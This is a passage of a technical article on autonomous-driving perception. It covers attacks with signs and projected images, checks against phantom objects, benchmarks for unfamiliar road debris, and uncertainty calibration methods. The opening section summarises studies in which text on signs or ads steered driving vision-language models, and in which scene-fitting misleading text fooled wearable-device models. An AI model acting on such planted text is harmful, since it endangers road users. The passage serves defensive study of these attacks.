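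Burbano and colleagues searched systematically for wording that worked, so these rates apply to signs chosen this way, not to whatever text a car happens to pass. They also tested research systems. Waymo checks the planned path separately, which should limit what a sign could make its cars do.

Driving models have to follow road signs, so they cannot simply ignore all text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that turned right because of an advertisement, then drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The surrounding scene can also cause models to misread text. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) used 781 generated images in which a printed word differed from the one the setting suggested. Models sometimes reported the expected word instead of the printed one, and removing the surrounding scene made four of them more accurate. Both errors could matter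 at road works, where signs often contradict what the road normally allows.

### Checking an object against the rest of the scene

Software can check a detected object against its apparent depth, size and location, and how long it has been there. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide at 30 metres looks as wide to a camera as a 25-centimetre picture of one at 10 metres. After the car has moved forward 5 metres, the picture looks twice as wide, while the real sign looks only a fifth wider. This size check fails for a full-size picture, and depth adds little because real signs are flat too. Depth is more useful for detecting an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, since a real person stands up from the surface.

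Nassi and colleagues built a checker called GhostBusters that uses only camera images. Four small networks each process one aspect of a sign: its surroundings, its surface, its brightness, and its apparent depth as the car moves. A fifth network combines their outputs. In a test on 5,108 images, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantom signs at a threshold that rejected no real ones. A single network doing the same job detected 97.6%.

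The real signs were all recorded on night drives around city streets, and the phantoms were projected onto nine surfaces. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, the false rejection rate could be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three. At that rate, a car that passed 200 signs a day would dismiss a real one every eight or nine days.

Real signs in unusual places are the most likely to be wrongly rejected. The network that examines surroundings learned where signs normally stand, so it would tend to reject a temporary stop sign on a stand in the middle of a lane. Checking signs against a map has the same drawback, because the map won't include a sign that a crew put up that morning. A location check would also have made the system less likely to recognize the pedestrian in Tempe.

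Requiring an object to persist filters out a sign that flashes up on a screen, but it also makes real signs easier to hide. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability 0.2. If one detection is enough, a fake sign is accepted 67% of the time, while an attempt to hide a real one almost never works. If the car needs three detections out of five, each attack succeeds about 6% of the time. That might be a good trade-off for stop signs, but it would be dangerous for people, because a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres while it waits one second for confirmation, and a child who runs out between parked cars may not be visible for that long before the car reaches them.

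A system that checks text against the scene has to decide which to trust when they disagree. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* proposes a system that compares the two. In one example, a drone ignored the words "Safe to land" on a roof because it detected people there. The system also obeyed a "Road Closed" sign. A closed road can look clear, so always trusting the scene over the text would have failed. Attackers can also choose text that suits the scene. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested models for wearable devices, found that misleading text worked better when it fitted its surroundings.

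A failed check should lower the probability that an object is real, without deleting the object. Suppose real pedestrians outnumber phantoms by 1,000 to 1, and a check flags 99.4% of phantoms but also 0.06% of real people. More than a third of the pedestrians it flags would be real, and the car should brake for them.

### From staged scenes to ordinary roads

A staged test measures how often a system fails in a particular scene. The failure rate on the road also depends on how often that scene occurs there, which the test doesn't measure because the experimenter chose the scene. Xiao and colleagues could find, for most objects, a background that fooled a network, but random backgrounds fooled it far less often, and real backgrounds are usually less misleading than random ones.

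None of the recalls described earlier involved a tampered sign or a projection. This is some evidence that such attacks have been rare, but not strong evidence, because a projection leaves no trace at the scene and brief braking for one may never be reported.

Results also transfer poorly from one system to another. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced failed on the commercial cars. But the method based on Eykholt and colleagues' work, which had an 18.9% success rate when transferred between research models, succeeded in all three runs in one combination on C2. An attack's low success rate on research models therefore doesn't show that a particular car is safe from it.

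For ordinary driving, accidental versions of these scenes probably matter more than attacks. Posters of people are common beside roads, and every car in a fleet passes the same ones. If one poster makes the software brake, it may do so for hundreds of cars a day, while a fleet in another city has no trouble. An operator could look for this without staging a scene, by checking its logs for how its cars braked at a billboard before and after the poster changed. If the software stayed the same over that period, the picture would be the main difference.

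## Tests with objects the system was never taught

An armchair may be lying in the lane, but few class lists have an entry for it. *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* (Hammam, 2026) describes two ways for a network to fail with such an object. It may miss the object or give it a known label with high certainty. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a lidar network labelled an armchair as part of the road. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows another network labelling a chair as a vehicle with high confidence. Labelling a chair as a vehicle is probably safer than labelling it as road, since a car normally brakes for a vehicle.

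Objects like these are a hazard. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

Developers have two main ways to deal with an object outside the class list. They can score how unfamiliar each part of the scene looks, or they can predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied without classifying what is there.

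### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel in an image, or every lidar point, a score for how poorly it fits the known classes. The simplest score uses the highest softmax share:

S = 1 − max(p₁, …, pₖ)

A pixel with shares of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08 gets a score of 0.45. Unlike softmax, the energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

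For raw scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.1, the energy E is −2.6. Subtracting 10 from each raw score leaves S unchanged at 0.45 but raises E to 7.4, so energy can flag a pixel for which every known class scored low. This works only if the network gives unfamiliar things low scores, which ordinary training never requires.

In outlier exposure, developers add sample objects from outside the class list to the training scenes and train the network to score them as unfamiliar. For cameras, they often cut objects out of everyday photographs and paste them onto streets. According to *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), the network may then learn to detect the odd texture of a pasted object. Li and colleagues avoid pasting by raising a random patch of road in a lidar scan into a smooth lump and labelling it unknown.

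Mask-based methods use a different kind of network, which divides a scene into regions called masks and estimates a class for each. To score a class at a pixel, the network multiplies the pixel's membership in each mask by the probability that the mask has that class, then adds up the results. Suppose a pixel on the armchair belongs to only one mask, with a strength of 0.1, and that mask is road with probability 0.9. The pixel's score for "road" is then 0.09, and its scores for other classes are even lower. Subtracting the highest class score from one gives an anomaly score of 0.91. Unlike softmax shares, these class scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at the same pixel. A method called RbA, for "rejected by all", flags regions on this basis.

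All these scores can also react to harmless variation. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found false alarms on clouds and trees, and reduced them by comparing image features with text descriptions of the known classes.

A monitor can also score the whole image. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a large pretrained network to extract an image's features, then estimates how common such features are in the driving system's training data. Such a monitor can react to fog as well as to a strange object, but the planner can't locate the object from a single score.

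### What the benchmarks filmed

Lost and Found, from 2016, has 1,068 stereo camera test images of objects placed on five streets. Fishyscapes reuses 275 of its images for testing and adds 1,000 ordinary street scenes with artificially inserted objects.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) uses only real images and has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 test images, in which an unfamiliar object can appear anywhere. The obstacle track evaluates only the drivable area ahead. The anomaly images came from the web, while the obstacle images were recorded for the benchmark in Germany and Switzerland, by day and in clear weather, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

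CODA draws its unusual objects from existing driving recordings. Its original 1,500 images have boxes around whole objects instead of pixel labels. Nekrasov and colleagues point out that some of these objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in a network's training data, so CODA is a weaker test of how a network handles unfamiliar objects.

The STU benchmark moved the test to lidar. Of its 70 sequences with anomalies, 68 were staged on quiet roads. Two people watched for traffic while a third put out an object such as a chair, a computer monitor or a surfboard, and a fourth drove past at no more than 50 km/h. The other two contain objects encountered by chance on public roads.

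*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, contains 12,661 lidar scans with matching views from six cameras, recorded in clear and cloudy weather, at night, in rain and in snow. The unknown objects include cardboard boxes, ladders and shopping carts, some placed by the team and some already there. The team recorded the unknown objects on different routes from the training recordings, so a network can't succeed by remembering the background.

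### How the benchmarks score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole range:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall after the detector flags the n highest-scoring pixels. If two of ten pixels are anomalous and the detector ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first anomalous pixel and 2/4 at the second, so AP is 0.75.

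The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) uses a single threshold, low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous pixels. FPR95 is the share of known pixels that the detector flags at that threshold. (Keser and colleagues define it the other way round, as the share of unknown images that a monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones, so their figures aren't comparable with those below.)

The table gives early and recent results as AP / FPR95. The early figures for SegmentMeIfYouCan come from He and colleagues, and the other camera figures come from Mu and colleagues. Each recent entry shows the method with the highest AP, except that DriveOSS has two recent entries because no method did well on both measures.

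| Benchmark | Early result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 28.0% / 72.0% (softmax) | 96.6% / 2.5% (LARAD) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 15.7% / 16.6% (softmax) | 95.3% / 0.07% (MultiShiftSeg) |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found images | 36.6% / 14.5% (SML, 2021) | 93.6% / 0.5% (PixOOD) |
| Fishyscapes, inserted objects | 48.7% / 16.8% (SML, 2021) | 98.0% / 0.04% (LARAD) |
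| STU, lidar | 5.2% / 58.1% (three networks combined, 2025) | 61.3% / 3.3% (Li and colleagues) |
| DriveOSS, lidar | None | 12.6% / 100% (RbA); 4.4% / 32.7% (LIDO) |

Camera methods have improved, even without outlier exposure. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% AP and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track without retraining the network or showing it any outliers.

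However, a method can do very well on one benchmark and poorly on another. PixOOD leads on the Lost and Found images, but on the anomaly track it has an AP of 68.9% and an FPR95 of 54.3%. LARAD has the reverse problem, with an AP of only 77.8% on the Lost and Found images. Mu and colleagues attribute this to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. A developer who chose a detector by its score on one benchmark could easily pick the wrong one for another kind of object.

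#### Lidar results

Li and colleagues' AP on STU is more than ten times the best earlier result. Performance depended heavily on the choice of sample outliers. On STU's validation set, training on leftover objects that fit no class, such as rubbish bins and parking meters, gave an AP of 2.1%. Adding the artificial lumps raised it to 11.0%, but using the lumps alone gave 67.1%. The leftover objects were too repetitive, and the network apparently learned to recognize those particular objects. They became useful only when Li and colleagues treated the "unknown" labels on them as uncertain, which brought AP to 74.2%.

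The improvement is smaller when we count objects instead of points. On the STU test set, Li and colleagues' detector found 25.6% of the unknown objects, while a simple method based on the highest raw class score found 26.1%. An object counted as found if the detected region overlapped it by more than half. But the new detector produced far fewer false objects.

On DriveOSS, RbA has the highest AP but an FPR95 of 100%. It ranks some unknown points near the top, which raises its AP, but it gives others such low anomaly scores that catching 95% of all unknown points means flagging every known point too. LIDO, a method from *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), has a more useful FPR95 of 32.7%, though this still means flagging nearly a third of the known points.

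Yan and colleagues also tested how detecting unknown objects affects recognition of known ones. They set LIDO's threshold to catch 95% of unknown points on the validation recordings. On the test recordings, its average overlap with the correct regions for known classes fell from 41% to 23%, because it flagged so many points from known classes as unknown.

The same formula can also give very different results on different networks. The softmax score rated a random unknown point as more unfamiliar than a random known one 79% of the time with one lidar network, but only 26% of the time with another. The second network was therefore usually more confident about the unknown point. Adding cameras to a third network improved its recognition of known classes on familiar routes by 13 percentage points, but made all five unfamiliarity scores worse at separating unknown points from known ones.

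Yan and colleagues didn't test the method that did well on STU, so the two sets of results don't show how much harder DriveOSS is. Both teams also scored each scan separately. A real car could compare successive scans, which might help with distant objects that appear as only a few points.

### Three thousand false alarms an hour

Suppose a car detects 60,000 known objects an hour, about 17 a second, and wrongly flags 5% of them as unknown. That makes 3,000 false alarms an hour. If the car also meets one unknown object an hour and flags it 95% of the time, only about one alarm in 3,200 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0016%.

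The detector in this example works reasonably well, since it is 19 times as likely to raise an alarm for an unknown object as for a known one. But known objects are 60,000 times as common, so almost all of its alarms are false.

This base rate also affects AP. Suppose a detector flags 95% of anomalous pixels and 1% of known ones. If one pixel in ten is anomalous, 91% of the flagged pixels are anomalous, but if one in 10,000 is, the figure falls below 1%. An animal in a web photograph may fill much of the picture, whereas Nekrasov and colleagues report that only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a typical STU scan are anomalous, so some of the gap between camera and lidar scores comes from the test data rather than the detectors. Because benchmark makers look for unusual objects, AP would be lower on an ordinary commute than on any of these benchmarks.

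FPR95 doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, but it counts pixels, and the number of wrong pixels doesn't determine the number of false objects. If a million pixels in an image show the road, a rate of 0.07% means 700 of them are wrongly flagged as anomalies. They might form one patch about 26 pixels square, which could look like a small obstacle, or hundreds of scattered specks that software can easily filter out.

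A developer can reduce false alarms in several ways. Ignoring objects outside the car's path would leave 30 false alarms an hour if only one known object in a hundred is in the path. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the original 3,000 an hour to 150 if errors in successive frames were independent, but they rarely are. Raising the threshold also removes false alarms, but the system then misses more unknown objects.

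The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Hammam mentions conservative planning and referral to a human as possible responses. Keeping slightly further away from 30 harmless objects an hour would hardly matter, but braking hard for them would be dangerous. If a fleet of a thousand cars referred every such object to remote assistance, it would send 30,000 questions an hour.

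### Predicting filled space

A learned occupancy network predicts whether each cell of a three-dimensional grid is filled. The grid might cover an area 80 metres square around the car to a height of 6.4 metres, with cells 40 centimetres on each side. That makes 200 × 200 × 16, or 640,000 cells. With cameras, the network typically works in five steps:

1. An image network turns each camera picture into a coarser map of features, which are numbers that summarize shape and texture.
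2. The system moves these features into the grid. It can estimate how far away each part of the picture is and spread its features along the line of sight accordingly, or it can start from each cell, work out where that cell would appear in each picture, and collect the features there.
3. It adds features from earlier moments, after shifting them to allow for the car's own motion.
4. A further network combines each cell's features with its neighbours', since filled cells usually adjoin other filled cells.
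5. The network gives each cell a raw score s and converts it to a probability of being filled, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The second step is the hardest with cameras, because every cell along one line of sight collects features from the same spot in the image. The network has to use overlapping views, motion and what it has learned about the sizes of things to determine which of those cells is filled. Lidar measures distance directly, so a lidar system can sort the points into cells and use the network mainly to fill the gaps.

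Unlike a plain occupancy grid, which updates each cell with Bayes' rule, a trained network can estimate the parts of an object that no sensor has observed, such as the far side of a parked van. Many of these networks also predict a class or a velocity for each occupied cell.

Nobody could label 640,000 cells by hand for every moment of a drive. Developers usually make the labels from lidar instead. They combine scans from many seconds of driving into one dense cloud of points, using the car's recorded motion to line them up. A cell that contains points counts as filled, and a cell that laser pulses passed through counts as free. Cells that no pulse reached have no label, and training ignores them. For a cell with label y (1 for filled, 0 for free) and predicted probability o, the training penalty is

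−[y log o + (1 − y) log(1 − o)]

If a cell is filled, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 2.30. Most cells are empty, so developers often give the filled ones extra weight. A network trained on these labels can run on a car that has only cameras, so only the recording car needs lidar.

Moving objects complicate the labels, because a cyclist who rides through the scene leaves a long smear of points. Developers can correct this with hand-drawn boxes that follow each moving object, but an unknown object may have no box.

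These labels don't require object names, so the cells a mattress occupies count as filled like any others. But the network learned what filled space looks like from particular examples. A camera-based network trained without any mattresses could classify one as a pale patch of road, much as the lidar network classified the armchair as road. Small objects are also difficult, because an object such as a brick takes up only a small part of a 40-centimetre cell, and most of the cell may be empty air or road surface.

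Direct tests of occupancy networks on unknown objects are harder to find than tests of unfamiliarity scores. None of the benchmarks described above evaluates occupancy predictions, though Yan and colleagues plan to extend DriveOSS to cover them.

### Do these tests measure danger?

People chose most of the strange objects in these benchmarks, so the objects may not represent what turns up on roads. LIDO inserts shrunken wardrobes and range hoods into lidar scans to stand in for debris. A ladder falling from a truck at motorway speed would be too dangerous to stage. STU and SegmentMeIfYouCan both use hidden test sets, which stop developers from tuning a detector to the answers but don't make the objects more typical. Naturally occurring objects would help more, but they are slow to collect.

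This bias weakens good results more than bad ones. If a detector misses a chair on an open road, that is a real failure however the chair got there. But a detector that finds 95% of the chairs and surfboards could still find a much smaller share of torn tyres and fallen branches. Because of the limits on learning to detect unknown inputs, there is also no general guarantee that success with one kind of object will carry over to another.

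Another objection is that unfamiliar objects aren't necessarily dangerous. An odd sculpture beside the road is harmless, while a familiar traffic cone in the middle of a lane is a hazard. Mu and colleagues built more than 6,000 training images of familiar objects in the wrong place by moving ordinary roadside objects onto the road without making their texture unusual. To address harmless unfamiliar objects, Yan and colleagues count an object as unknown only if it is on the drivable surface or immediately next to it, which excludes a bench far from the road.

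*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the response depend on the car's plan. Its system generates several versions of the scene that fit the sensor data, plans a path through each, and estimates how much knowing the true version would improve the plan. It calls a larger, slower model only when the expected improvement is worth the delay. In simulation, this halved the number of unnecessary calls compared with a fixed schedule. This is a sensible way to ignore the sculpture, but it depends on the system generating the true version. If perception classifies the armchair as road with high confidence, the system may never generate a version with an obstacle there.

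Occupancy prediction has a similar problem, since a filled cell could contain a plastic bag or a rock. The difference often doesn't matter, because the planner can easily steer around either one if the next lane is free. Otherwise, the system must also estimate how much harm hitting the object would do, which Waymo's system apparently got wrong for the utility pole.

A bag may flutter or slide in the wind while a rock stays still, so motion can help distinguish them. But cameras and lidar measure only the outside of a closed cardboard box, so one look can't show whether it is empty or full of tiles, and no amount of training data would change that.

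## Measurements of whether stated confidence can be trusted

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Developers measure it by comparing the model's outputs with labelled recordings. Suppose a perception model gives a cardboard box in the lane a 0.2 probability of being full of tiles. The planner can weigh that risk against the drawbacks of braking, but its decision is sound only if about a fifth of the boxes given this probability are full.

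### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and weights each gap by the bin's share of all predictions:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |confidenceᵢ − accuracyᵢ|

If a detector reports 100 objects at a confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. With no other detections, the ECE is also 0.2. If it also reports 300 objects at 0.6 and 180 are right, the second bin has no gap and the ECE falls to 0.05, although the detector is just as overconfident at 0.9 as before.

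Calibration errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 1,000 detections each have a confidence of 0.9. Of the 900 made during the day, 855 are right, and of the 100 made at night, 45 are right. Overall accuracy is 90%, so the ECE is zero even though most of the night detections are wrong.

A perfectly calibrated detector can still give confidence scores that don't help distinguish correct detections from mistakes. This happens, for example, when 70% of its detections are correct and it gives every detection a confidence of 0.7. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates correct detections from mistakes.

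A correct detection must put the object in the right place. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of ECE. The first accepts any detection close enough to a real object. The second gives less credit the further off the detection is, so one that is 1 metre off counts as half right and one that is 2 metres off counts as wrong. The paper averages the results over classes so that cars, which are common, don't hide errors on rarer road users.

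Studies use different formulas for ECE, so their figures are often not comparable. Hammam, for example, gives every bin equal weight, which would change the 0.05 above to 0.1.

### How the methods work and what they cost

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier after training. The developer divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

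To choose T, the developer runs the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on and keeps the temperature that gives the lowest average −log p for the correct class. With the earlier raw scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes the shares from 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08 to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label doesn't change. The method adds one division per score, which takes almost no time.

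Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times, with different units off each time, which takes longer than a single run. The average output gives the class probabilities, and variation between the runs indicates epistemic uncertainty.

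Five runs can take five times as long as one. If a single run takes 30 milliseconds, the other four add 120 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.8 metres. Restricting dropout to the last few layers saves most of this time because the earlier layers run only once. However, the runs then don't measure uncertainty in the earlier layers.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values. The networks tend to agree on inputs like their training examples and to disagree more on unfamiliar ones, where training did less to determine their outputs. Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one, although separate processors can run them at the same time.

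Developers can use an ensemble to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They start with entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two classes, entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if each has half. The entropy of the networks' average output measures total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies measures the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. Here are three cases for two networks that each estimate the probability of a pedestrian:

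| Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Difference (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both networks output 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. When one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, each is fairly confident but they disagree, so over half the uncertainty counts as epistemic. A planner that received only the average, 0.5, couldn't distinguish these two cases. When both output 0.99, the calculated uncertainty is almost zero, even if the object is a poster. Networks that share training data can make the same mistakes, and an ensemble doesn't reveal mistakes that all its members make.

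Evidential networks aim to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a single run. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence eᵢ, which can't be negative. With aᵢ = eᵢ + 1 and S equal to the sum of all the aᵢ, the probability of a class and the overall uncertainty are

pᵢ = aᵢ / S and u = K / S

With three classes and no evidence for any of them, each class has a probability of one third and u is 1. If each class has 99 units of evidence, the probabilities are still one third, but u falls to 0.01. In the second case, the evidence is plentiful but conflicting. The values aᵢ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and S is its strength.

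This adds very little computing time. Its weakness is that the network learns how much evidence to output, so training has to teach it to output little for unfamiliar things. The tests with unknown objects show that this is difficult.

For positions, a network can predict a variance, σ², along with each box coordinate, μ. If the true value is y, the training penalty is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

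If the network places an object 2 metres from its true position, the penalty is 7.3 for a predicted σ of 0.5 metres, 1.2 for 2 metres and 2.3 for 10 metres. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the size of the error, so the network learns to predict a larger σ for the kinds of objects it usually places badly. Predicting σ adds a few outputs per box.

Predicted variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which predicted variance varied with occlusion, distance and image quality, but was typically miscalibrated until developers corrected it. A developer can check calibration by counting how many true positions lie close to the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% should lie within one predicted standard deviation and about 95% within two.

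### Results on familiar streets

Hammam accepted only methods that add no computing time while the car drives. The resulting camera network outputs a Dirichlet distribution for every pixel, and another component adds randomness to its internal features. Hammam trained it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities, and compared it with an ordinary network and an evidential one on other Cityscapes images.

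| Network | ECE (percentage points) | Largest gap in any bin (percentage points) | Wrong pixels flagged as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.12 | 4.53 | 18% |
| Evidential | 0.54 | 1.48 | 44% |
| Hammam's | 0.23 | 1.15 | 70% |

The last column is an average over all possible thresholds for calling a pixel uncertain. It matters more here than ECE, because the ordinary network flagged fewer than a fifth of its mistakes even though its ECE was only about one percentage point. Hammam's network gave better uncertainty estimates and also classified pixels slightly more accurately.

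Hammam then used the uncertainty to discard detections with a certainty below 60%. This raised average precision from 45.1% to 57.2% but lowered recall from 39.4% to 37.5%. Along with false detections, the filter removed about one in twenty of the real objects that the network had found. The filter's value depends on what those real objects were, which neither percentage shows.

All these figures come from streets like the ones in the training set. When Hammam ran the detector on three other driving datasets, its average precision fell on each, and it fell most, to 37.3%, on recordings from Audi's test vehicles. The calibration results above can't show whether confidence fell by the right amount on those datasets.

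### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes, or a range of positions, that should contain the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any model, however poor its probabilities, in four steps:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Each case gets a score that is higher when the model did worse, such as 1 minus the share it gave the correct class.
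3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error target. With 99 scores and a target of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new object, the set includes every class whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set includes every class with a share of at least 0.2. For an object with shares of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.37 for "cyclist" and 0.08 for "vehicle", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

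The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 99 held-out cases and that the order of the cases doesn't matter. When all 100 scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the new case's score is then equally likely to be in any position. It has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90 positions, where it is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score. The true class is therefore in the set with a probability of at least 90%.

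The error target sets the minimum amount of held-out data a developer needs. For a target of 1 in 1,000, that minimum is 999 scores. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and only the set containing every class satisfies the guarantee.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have collected, so any one set will usually give a true rate a few points above or below it. It is an average over all objects too. If 80% of objects are vehicles, and the predicted set of classes includes the correct one for 95% of them, the average reaches 90% even if the rate for everything else is only 70%. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each class if they have enough examples of each. Ries and colleagues found that doing so improved coverage, which is how often the true value falls inside the predicted range, and hardly widened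 the ranges.

For a box, the score can be the distance between a predicted coordinate and the true one. If the threshold is 8 pixels, the range is the prediction plus or minus 8 pixels. A box has four coordinates, so Ries and colleagues allow each true coordinate a 2.5% chance of falling outside its range, which keeps the chance that any of the four does so at or below 10%.

A fixed range is wider than necessary for a clear, nearby car and may be too narrow for a blurred one. Ries and colleagues therefore divided each error by its predicted σ before sorting the errors, then multiplied the resulting threshold by the new object's σ. With a threshold of 2, the range is plus or minus 3 pixels when σ is 1.5 pixels, and plus or minus 12 pixels when σ is 6.

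They tested this on KITTI and BDD, two collections of ordinary driving scenes, and on the unusual objects in CODA. The scaled ranges overlapped the true boxes up to 19% better than fixed ones. They also had up to 39% lower interval scores, which penalise both wide ranges and ranges that exclude the true value. Coverage didn't fall, even when the calibration and test data came from different collections. A car that already predicts σ needs only one more multiplication per coordinate, because the sorting happens in advance.

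### New cities and new weather

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) reported that calibration worsens as inputs move away from the training data. This is still a problem for detectors in unfamiliar domains. The 2026 survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* concludes that their confidence is often too high or too low, and that the error can differ by class, object size and part of the image.

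Calibration error can rise sharply on a new set of images, even when the images are simple. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained on two collections of digit images had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.5% on similar images and 16.2% on a third collection.

Temperature scaling does little about this because it applies the same correction to every input. Suppose a temperature chosen in clear weather correctly lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.9. In fog, detections with the same raw scores might be right only 60% of the time, but their confidence would still be 0.9.

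Correcting confidences after training can still help. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Kuzucu and colleagues on street scenes with added fog. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the success rate observed at about that level, without reversing their order. This cut a location-aware calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0. The remaining error is large, and adjusting confidences doesn't correct misplaced boxes.

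Beemelmanns and colleagues adjust the correction for each object. Their detector represents each possible object as a list of 256 numbers. They estimate how common such lists are among correctly detected training objects, and change the temperature when a new list is unusual. For both a camera and a lidar detector, this gave better calibration than the standard corrections, on familiar data and under changed conditions. The method still depends on unfamiliar objects having unusual features, and some don't, such as the dogs that resembled cats.

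Evidential methods also show some promise. In *EvCenterNet*, Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023) trained an evidential detector on KITTI, and it had better precision than its base model on two other driving datasets. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) extends the evidential approach to box positions. In its tests on three driving datasets, uncertainty about position separated correct detections from mistakes, and did so better as conditions moved further from training. But a detector can rank its detections well by reliability and still assign confidence values that are too high for all of them.

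#### When the conformal guarantee fails

The rank argument requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Held-out cases from clear days in Phoenix are not exchangeable with a new case from a snowy night in Detroit. Successive frames from one drive may not be exchangeable either, because they tend to share errors, so developers need to collect cases from many drives.

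In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) measured how coverage changes as image quality worsens. Their system combines conformal sets with a second threshold, above which it abstains. They chose that threshold to catch as many unreliable predictions as possible while rejecting few reliable ones. On small photographs of everyday objects, coverage fell from 92.3% to 77.2% as motion blur increased, against a target of 90%. At 77.2%, the sets missed the true class more than twice as often as intended.

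Abstention on the same blurred photographs rose from 27% to 58%, so the system did become more cautious. On a harder collection, it abstained about half the time in all conditions. On three-dimensional shapes, which stood in for lidar data, abstention rose from 13.5% to 46% in heavy simulated rain. The paper's summary gives a range of 13.5% to 63.4%, but this combines the lowest rate for shapes with the highest for photographs, so no single system changed that much. A car can't abstain on half of what is in front of it, and none of the tests used driving scenes.

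A change in conditions can also make the ranges too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated path forecasts on vehicles moving at less than 5 metres per second, then tested them on faster ones. Coverage was 99.8% instead of the intended 90%, because fast vehicles mostly follow straighter paths. Ranges this wide are safe, but the planner would avoid space that no vehicle was going to enter. Calibrating on fast traffic and then driving in slow traffic would probably make the ranges too narrow, which is more dangerous.

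The same paper tested pedestrian forecasts at places absent from the training data and found average coverage of 90.9%, but it used half of each place's recordings for calibration. The model can be new to a city as long as the calibration data come from there, so one practical remedy is to collect labelled local data before starting a service.

#### What adaptive versions can repair

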